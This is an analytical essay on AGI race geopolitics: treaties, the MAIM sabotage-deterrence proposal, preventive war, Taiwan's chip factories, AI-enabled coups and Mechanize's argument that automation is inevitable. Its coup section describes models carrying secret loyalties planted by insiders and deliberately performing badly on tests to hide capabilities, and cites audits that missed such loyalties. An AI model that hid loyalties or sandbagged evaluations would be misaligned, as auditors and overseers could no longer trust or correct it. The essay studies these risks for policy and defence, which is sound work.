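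A pause by the leader may also encourage a rival to gamble. Suppose that the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model would win 88% of the time if both sides paused. By their formulas, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those two ratios, only the leader pauses. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models such races, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

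The leader must also want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has said it intends to achieve global AI dominance but has shown little concern about alignment. A government that has justified years of haste by the danger of coming second will find it hard to explain why it should now let its rival catch up. A lead allows caution, but it doesn't make caution likely unless the government has committed itself in advance, for example with a law that stops development when a model fails certain tests.

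### Could a treaty hold?

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing, who thinks compliance would be "near-impossible to enforce". Their pessimism makes most sense if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whenever it can. In a trust dilemma, a country that values restraint has a reason to cheat only if it fears that the other side will, so inspections need only keep that fear low enough to prevent cheating. In Katzke and Futerman's example of a trust dilemma, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

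Inspection has often been the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology has many civilian uses and its civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart, as with AI in general. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of the economy. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

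By late 2026 part of this argument looks weaker. Anthropic's Claude, a commercial product, already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. If superintelligence develops from ordinary products, inspectors who can count the chips in a data centre may still struggle to tell whether a company is using them to serve customers or to design its next model. A treaty might have to limit the total computing power that companies use for AI research, which would cost them much more than a ban on one special project.

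Like Yudkowsky's ban, a treaty would probably be temporary, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that inspectors would have to look for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Severe economic sanctions are the usual tool, but a country that expected to dominate the world might accept them.

Offering the follower rewards might help where threats don't. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, because a follower that cheats loses those benefits. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

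Governments could also share alignment research, a much smaller step than a ban. Rendall and colleagues propose this because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States likewise shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or mistakenly launched Soviet weapon would have endangered Americans too. Sharing alignment research would need no inspections, and either rival could start alone. Governments might still hesitate, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon.

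## How rival states might respond: sabotage, war and deterrence

A country that cannot get a treaty may try to stop its rival by force. If it expects to be powerless in two years, it may prefer to take a large risk now, while it can still fight. Political scientists call an attack made for this reason preventive. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

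The leader's good intentions do not remove this motive. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A government in Russia's position would gain by attacking if:

fall in the chance of domination × cost of domination > rise in the chance of war × cost of war

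Suppose an attack would cut the chance of domination from 60% to 30% and raise the chance of a major war from 2% to 12%. The attack would then be worthwhile unless the war was more than three times as bad as domination.

So a preventive attack makes sense for a government only if it believes its rival is about to become dominant, it can find the rival's project, the attack has a good chance of working, and the retaliation would be bearable.

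Leaders' beliefs about AI may be the hardest factor to predict. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack but also less careful about losing control of AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND analysis which found that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Teaching officials how powerful AI could become might therefore make them more careful about losing control but also more likely to attack. Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell what AGI will do for its army, but a memo offered Trump's team dominance "for the next century."

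### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They reject a Manhattan Project for AGI because it assumes that rivals would sit still while the United States built a weapon to dominate them. The project would need enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide, so China would probably see it coming and take hostile countermeasures. (Schmidt's own think tank had recommended several large government AGI programmes two months earlier.)

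Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a different situation, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to build superintelligence alone must assume that its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers hold back because the victim of an attack could still destroy the attacker. MAIM relies on rivals acting first rather than retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

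The attacks would become more severe in stages:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage damages training runs, perhaps in ways that look like ordinary faults.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power supply.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the buildings and the power stations.
5. If the project still continues, the rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

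Each stage gives the leader a chance to back down before the next. To keep escalation under control, the plan's supporters want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, let each other inspect data centres, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will make governments accept inspections, which could later support an enforceable agreement.

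Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is a forecast that great powers will sabotage each other's AI projects. The second is that the resulting standoff is the safest realistic path, and that governments should try to make it stable. The forecast could be right even if the standoff would be very dangerous.

### When to attack, and whether it would work

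MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that MAIM as described doesn't give rivals a clear threshold to monitor when deciding whether to attack. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human help. Abecassis thinks this may be too late, because such a system could quickly produce a weapon capable of disabling a nuclear arsenal. The leader could also approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, a rival watching Claude take the lead in a quarter of Anthropic's AI research during 2026 would have had no obvious point at which to attack.

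Outsiders would also struggle to see what was happening. A model trained to write better software will probably become better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it, and developers can add abilities after training ends. Inspections could help, but Abecassis argues that a rival needs them to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a convincing threat to get them. He would therefore set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the earlier threshold would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

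Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give self-improving AI months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. This shows that vague threats can deter, but rival states may be unable to tell from outside whether a training run has crossed a dangerous threshold, whereas everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the power grid.

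Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, partly because a victim may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the fear of losing a project can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

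The effect of a delay depends on the size of the lead. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, a rival that keeps working will overtake it. That could be enough to prevent one country from dominating another, though Abecassis is right that a delay would not end the danger from superintelligence. The former leader, now two months behind, would have its own reason to attack. The two could keep sabotaging each other for years, unless they agreed to slow down together or one of the attacks started a war.

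Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to stop its project, because it loses the project whether it gives it up or has it destroyed. If dominance is worth ten times what the project costs and sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, the remaining 20% chance of success is still worth twice the cost. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would be expensive and slow, and that a government which pressed on would reveal its intentions. They say MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a determined government down.

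Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AGI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American laboratories could therefore make war more likely while reducing the risk of theft. Leaving the laboratories open to sabotage would also be risky, because criminals and terrorists could use the same weaknesses to steal models.

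### Would nuclear powers fight over AI?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories.

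In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also think war is unlikely. They find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows what it is worth and may have become strong enough to strike with less fear of the consequences. If so, the danger of war would continue after a state wins the race, because the winner might attack the country in second place for much the same reason that a project might attempt a pivotal act.

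Delaney gives rough odds for the case in which the United States leads. He puts the chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power at 70%. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it attacks and delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result would be 51% if each step were 80% likely, and about 13% if each were 50% likely. Cyberattacks alone could cause the delay, so the result is not an estimate of the chance of war.

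Small attacks are much more likely than large ones because they are harder to deter. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a government might hope to hide its part in a cyberattack or a fire. Mueller and two colleagues add that the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race, which might sacrifice its own weaker AI programme to destroy the leader's. Dangers that both sides share might restrain them more. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that risks such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

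### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. China could slow American AI by blockading Taiwan or destroying its factories, without attacking American soil. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

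Chips already in American data centres would keep working if the supply from Taiwan were cut off, so a cutoff might do too little to stop a project that was a year from superintelligence. A government that expected to be dominated in five years would have more to gain from a cutoff, so Taiwan could be in greatest danger well before anyone is close to superintelligence.

American export controls may increase that danger. The fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it would lose if the factories stopped. The United States could build more factories at home, but this would take years, and it might be less willing to defend Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips.

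A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to attacks on the AI industry. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or its army. Delaney thinks sabotage on American soil would seem much less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

### Could faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals can do. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks a long period of half-finished, secret AI systems could be similar. That period would be shorter if development were fast, and open enough for rivals to follow.

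Kreps also expects AGI to help, because governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect an economy. They would need to share methods for testing their systems and some common assumptions, but not the systems themselves. If American and Chinese systems then gave similar warnings about a planned move, both governments might avoid it.

Kreps is right that uncertainty about AI is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that a country could enter a war without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. AI could also shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker state might automate its nuclear launch decisions for fear of losing the chance to launch.

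But better information removes only one cause of war. A government that is certain its rival will dominate it next year has more reason to attack than one that is unsure. Speed makes this worse, because power shifts further before the two sides can agree. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that hides it. In another chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

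Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, there is less uncertain time left to shorten, and openness matters more than extra speed.

### Giving rivals less reason to attack

Several analysts would rather reduce the motive for an attack than threaten one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Although spare data centres and backup power do not threaten anyone, they would make sabotage less effective, which could worry a rival that depended on it.

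Any assurance the leader gives its rivals has to hold even after the leader wins. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. China would need some way to verify that the AI had been trained this way, and an American government might not want to accept such a strict limit on itself.

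### One year to dominance

Suppose China learns that an American company's AI has begun to improve itself, and expects the United States to be dominant within a year. The table compares five options using invented probabilities. Domination counts as a loss of 100. The last two columns show the expected loss if a major war is five times as bad as domination, and if it is equally bad.

| China's choice | Chance of domination | Chance of major war | Loss if war is five times as bad | Loss if war is equally bad |
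|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and copy what it can | 70% | 2% | 80 | 72 |
| Cyberattacks | 55% | 4% | 75 | 59 |
| Covert physical sabotage | 45% | 8% | 85 | 53 |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 25% | 35% | 200 | 60 |
| Talks, backed by cyberattacks | 40% | 4% | 60 | 44 |

If China waits, it runs little risk of war and might still steal the improved AI. But China has fewer advanced chips than the US, so it could run fewer copies. Cyberattacks between states are already common and might gain China a few months. Physical sabotage, which could include hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections, would probably cause longer delays. But if a plot killed Americans and was exposed, the US government would find it much harder to ignore.

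Talks look best under both assumptions, provided that China accepts limits on its own AI. If China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would have strong reason to escalate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Even a year is very little time to negotiate such an agreement.

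With these figures, missile strikes are China's best choice only if a major war is less than about half as bad as domination. But if the talks collapse and the company learns to block cyberattacks and sabotage, China must choose between waiting and missiles. Striking is then the better choice if war is up to about 1.4 times as bad as domination. A leader that only improves its defences could therefore push its rival towards the most violent option.

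The leader can also reduce China's expected loss from waiting, shown in the first row of the table. If inspections and a share in the technology convinced China that its chance of being dominated was 30% instead of 70%, that loss would fall to 40 or 32, lower than for any other choice.

Russia would be harder to satisfy. It has no AI programme close behind the American one, so a delay of a few months would not let it catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in this position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia also has far more nuclear weapons than China.

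## The danger of a coup by those who control the leading project

Even if a country reaches AGI first without starting a war, a small group within it could stage an AI-enabled coup, seizing power illegitimately with AI in place of human supporters. The group might be a company's executives, a president and some aides, or a handful of generals. If the country's lead were decisive, whoever took over its government would also gain power over the rest of the world.

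### Why seizing power has taken so many people

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a plot against Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters ran the army and the security services, but they could not get enough people to carry out their orders. Officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

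Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the point that dependence on other people limits dictators as well as elected presidents. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A soldier who thinks nobody else will join a coup has a strong reason to stay out.

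Recruiting supporters also risks exposure. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 5% chance of reporting them. If they approach 20 people, the chance that nobody reports them is 36%, but if they approach 100, it is only 0.6%. A plotter with an army of obedient machines might not have to approach anyone. Such a plotter also would not have to fear betrayal by fellow conspirators, which Bostrom lists as one of the things that hold human groups back.

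A coup could succeed even if machines made up only part of the army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some coups have needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

But automation does not have to make coups easier. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. The danger depends on whom the machines obey and on AI becoming far more capable than it is today. Forethought assumes systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

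### Whom the machines would obey

It may seem natural to build AI staff that obey the head of an institution in everything, because the head has a right to give most orders. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first. People may not notice this gap until a president gives an illegal order.

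A company could make a similar mistake by using AI engineers that follow any legal instruction. These engineers would help an executive do dangerous things that no law forbids, which might include giving the next model a hidden loyalty to that executive.

Telling AI to obey the law does not fully solve the problem. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may both claim to have the law on their side. Forethought considers several ways for an AI to decide:

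- It could follow what the authors of its rules intended, but this would give those authors enormous power.
- It could defer to a committee, but then the committee could stage a coup.
- It could rely on its own reading of the text, but somebody might find a loophole.

Forethought's most confident advice is to test the rules against as many strange cases as possible beforehand. Human soldiers face the same dilemma but resolve it in different ways, so a plotter can't be sure how thousands of them will react. Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all react the same way, and a plotter with access to the model could learn how in advance.

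A hidden loyalty would be harder to deal with, because the AI would appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. At present, an executive would find it very difficult to give a leading model such a loyalty secretly, because the work takes many skilled people. If AI did all the research, there might be no engineers left to notice. Each generation of AI would also help to build the next, so the loyalty could pass to systems that the army bought years later, and careful checks at the time of purchase might come too late.

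*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) offers some early evidence about detecting secret loyalties. In its tests, audits without access to a model's inner workings mostly missed the planted loyalties, while monitoring the training data caught them reliably. Auditors' chances of finding a hidden loyalty therefore depend heavily on what the company lets them see. They also need tools as good as the company's own. If one project is far ahead, nobody else may be able to check its models, and the AI it uses to check them may have the same hidden loyalty.

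### Who would have the strongest AI

Even AI without any improper loyalty could help a small group take over if nobody else had AI as capable. The number of leading projects may shrink because training costs rise or because one project automates its research and leaves the others behind. Inside each project, AI may replace the researchers who now use the strongest models every day. That could leave a chief executive and a few officials in command of millions of expert AI workers.

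Companies already use new models internally for months before they release them. If AI research were running at ten times normal speed, a three-month delay would put insiders 30 months of progress ahead of the public. Developers have good reasons to withhold a model that could help terrorists, but withholding it also reduces the number of people who could notice or resist the developers' own misuse.

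Exclusive access and hidden loyalties reinforce each other. An executive with sole access to the best AI researchers could build a loyalty into an AI that outsiders lacked the skill to detect. That AI could deliberately do badly in tests, so that outsiders underestimated the capabilities the executive controlled.

### Routes to power

A president whose robot soldiers obeyed presidential orders over the law could use them to shut down the legislature. A company executive who secretly controlled the army's AI could do the same without holding any office. A group far ahead in hacking might seize or disable military systems even if those systems followed the law and no one secretly controlled them. All of this works only if the army is already heavily automated, and armies have reason to be cautious about automating. But they will be less cautious if they think a rival is automating faster, so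 a race with China could make a coup at home more likely.

A company could also build a private army. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its whole workforce and builds a huge industry of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make drones and seizes the capital. Until now, nobody could build such an army quickly or in secret, because the work took years and thousands of people knew about it. Automation could remove the need to involve those people, but factories would still take time to build and be hard to hide. The government would therefore probably have some warning if it monitored what the factories could make as well as what they were making.

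An elected leader could dismantle checks on the government without robot soldiers. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A tax office that can investigate only a few thousand people a year has to choose its cases carefully, but with a million AI investigators it could go after every prominent critic of the government without breaking the law. AI could also help the leader win elections, find loopholes and watch opponents. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, the leader would depend less on citizens.

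The leader could then use AI to replace officials who might object. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The third in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. There would have been no such outcry if an AI official had simply obeyed.

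Of these routes, the elected leader's seems the most likely. It needs the least advanced AI, and there may never be a day when everyone can see that a coup has begun. It also has the most recent precedents. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that democracies now erode more often through leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups.

### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

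Some of the people building AGI have worried about one another for a decade. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* also quotes his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

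A year later two of Musk's co-founders had the same fear about him. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. Its founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and were negotiating over a new for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. He wanted about a quarter of the influence on the larger board.

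On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that this structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they feared he would choose to keep it as the company got closer to AGI, whatever his intentions at the time. They also rejected his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

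They also had doubts about Sam Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that the discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it over its change to a for-profit company, and it chose them to support its side. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* gives much the same account of the power struggle, which ended with Altman as chief executive. At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that the co-founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children (Fortune, 2026). The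 jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to another Fortune report (2026).

Nobody in these emails was planning a coup. The founders wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's hands, but they could not agree on how to set up a company that would do this. The board they eventually had was also a weak check on Altman. It dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman later said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", California Insider reports. The staff had more power than the board because the company could not run without them. If AI did their work, they would lose that power, whether they wanted to use it to support or oppose their chief executive.

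### One project or several?

Several proposals would merge the leading Western developers into one project, usually under the American government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with letting several projects compete.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition. Rival companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible, and a monopoly would have less reason to do either. Regulation could reduce harmful competition without a merger, if governments regulated well.

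The effect of a single project on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all the chips could give the United States a longer lead and more time for caution. But the project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. Pausing would also be harder if the government had set up the project to beat China.

A single project would probably be more secure, because there would be fewer systems to protect and the government could help protect them. But it would also be a more tempting target, so spies would try harder and might start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had.

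The clearest disadvantage of a single project is that it would lack outside checks. With several projects, experts at one company can examine another's models, and the army can use AI from one supplier to watch AI from another. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell good models to the public. A single project would have no equally capable critics, and it would work closely with the president. It could promise to publish its risk assessments and share its models, but those would be policies that its leaders could reverse once they had enough power.

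Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would be "probably net bad", mainly for this reason, but it is very unsure. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others do. The conclusion depends partly on that estimate. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but raise the risk of a coup by three percentage points, from 2% to 5%. If both disasters are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile when the risk of losing control is 30%, because that risk falls by six points, but not when it is 10%, because it falls by only two. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce the risk of losing control much, because China would probably speed up.

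A good version of either arrangement may be much better than a bad version of the other. For example, a central project could train and test the most powerful models, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. Or several companies could develop AI but need a central body's approval to train a much stronger model.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how a government could run a single project, without taking a position on whether one should exist. Congress would set up a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to block the training or internal use of a model. The board would need a supermajority to approve steps that might be irreversible. Any technical employee could briefly stop a training run, and longer stops would need approval from more senior people. With no domestic competitors, the project could set one list of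 danger signs that require a pause, without worrying that a less careful company would ignore them.

These measures are mainly for accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse's report leaves concentration of power out of scope, but it asks the project to plan for an "internal coup", which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Intervention would work only if the army did not depend on the project's own AI. The board could stop the training of an unsafe model, but it would have little say over strategy and much less power to stop a president from misusing a model that was safe.

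An international project would divide control between governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project could turn into a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it, under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty. A president who wanted to misuse the AI would have to overcome foreign partners as well as domestic opponents. But Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* warns that involving more countries could make secrets harder to protect and decisions slower, and that the project might fall behind its competitors.

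### Safeguards

The safeguards Forethought proposes in its report on coups apply whether there is one project or many, but they would matter most if there were only one.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI refuses illegal orders and requests to create hidden loyalties | A leader using AI openly to seize power | The law may be unclear, or the leader may change the rules |
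| Independent experts audit models for hidden loyalties | Secret control by an executive, official or foreign state | Auditors may have weaker AI or too little access |
| Several institutions can use the strongest AI | A monopoly on strategic advice, hacking or AI research | More people could leak or misuse it |
| The army buys AI from several suppliers | One supplier controlling the army | The suppliers may all rely on the same underlying AI |
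| Several officers must approve large robot operations | A coup by one commander or president | Decisions may be too slow in a war, or the officers may conspire |

How widely to share a capability depends on what it can do. Forethought would share the capability to give strategic advice with the public where possible. The people who defend critical systems would get hacking capabilities before anyone else. Almost nobody could use capabilities for weapons research, and several parts of government would oversee them. Companies would also need security that prevents any executive from altering a model or removing its safeguards alone.

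Dividing the army's AI between suppliers has some support from history. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research on coups which found that dividing armed force between separate organisations makes power harder to seize. But the division helps only if the other forces will act against a coup. A third of the army may be enough to seize power if one supplier's robots surround the parliament while the rest wait for orders from a president who is already under arrest.

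Some outside checking has begun. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which is a check as long as employees can use the company's strongest models and see how it trains them. The check would be much weaker if AI replaced most employees and only a few executives kept full access.

A determined leader could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought replies that removing some of them would require another party's consent. A government cannot change a supplier's contract terms alone, for example, and a company that stops sharing information with the legislature will meet resistance. Forethought also expects that many of the people who might seize power would try only if they got an easy chance. Safeguards could stop most of these people, even if they could not stop someone who had planned a coup for years.

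### Could the warnings cause a coup?

Warnings about coups may also make coups more likely. If a president and the head of a leading AI company each learn that the other could soon take over, each has a reason to act first, much like a country considering an attack on a rival's data centres.

Suppose that a faction values constitutional government at 80, ruling alone at 100, and either failing in its own coup or being ruled by its rival at 0. Any coup attempt has a 60% chance of success, and if the rival's attempt fails, constitutional government survives. Acting first is then worth 60. Waiting is worth less than 60 if the rival is more than about 42% likely to attempt a coup. A warning meant to prevent a coup could therefore cause one if it raises the faction's estimate of that likelihood from 20% to 50%.

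If safeguards cut the chance of success to 40%, acting first is worth only 40, while waiting is worth at least 48 even if the rival is certain to try. So warnings are most dangerous when they come long before any protection, or when the protection restrains only one side. For example, a law that gave the president control of every company's AI to stop executives from seizing power would give them a reason to act before it passed.

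Forethought hopes that powerful people will support safeguards now because none of them knows who will be in a position to take over. This hope is more plausible while several companies are close together than after one has pulled ahead, because the leader would then have a good idea of who would win.

Fear has already led to competition in a milder case. Fortune reports Altman's testimony that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI. Musk started another competitor, xAI, five years after leaving OpenAI. As a result, control of AI became less concentrated, but more companies were racing to build it.

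## The argument that full automation cannot be stopped

Every argument for haste so far has depended on who builds AGI first. The founders of Mechanize argue instead that machines will take over all human work whoever builds them, so people may as well have the benefits sooner.

Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, all formerly of Epoch AI, started Mechanize in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, they began with software development but want to automate the whole economy. Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments to the leading AI developers. In these simulated workplaces, a developer gives its model a task, such as fixing a faulty program. The environment grades the work, and the developer uses the grades to train the model to do such tasks well.

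In August 2026 Google was in talks to license this technology and hire some of the staff for around $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) put the staff at about 35, so the price came to more than $40 million per employee. By 12 September Google had completed the hiring deal, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The founders have had a commercial interest in automation, which is a reason to check their argument but doesn't make it wrong.

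### Why the founders think automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Physics and earlier inventions fix the order in which technologies can appear. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one.
3. If a technology gives quick and overwhelming advantages, those who abstain fall behind those who adopt it, so efforts to prevent it fail.
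4. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only assists them.
5. It will therefore come, and people can only choose whether to hasten it themselves or wait for others to do so.

They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it will still reach the valley floor.

Their main evidence is that people often make the same invention independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process still used to make the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for almost the same telephone. In a more recent example, Barnett and his co-founders estimate that enough computing power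 to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. They are weaker evidence that a society could not have prevented an invention, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell. The sample is also biased, because inventions that were possible but never made left no patents.

The founders also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had gone over 10,000 years without contact. Yet both had irrigation, currency, cities built on rectangular grids, a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army.

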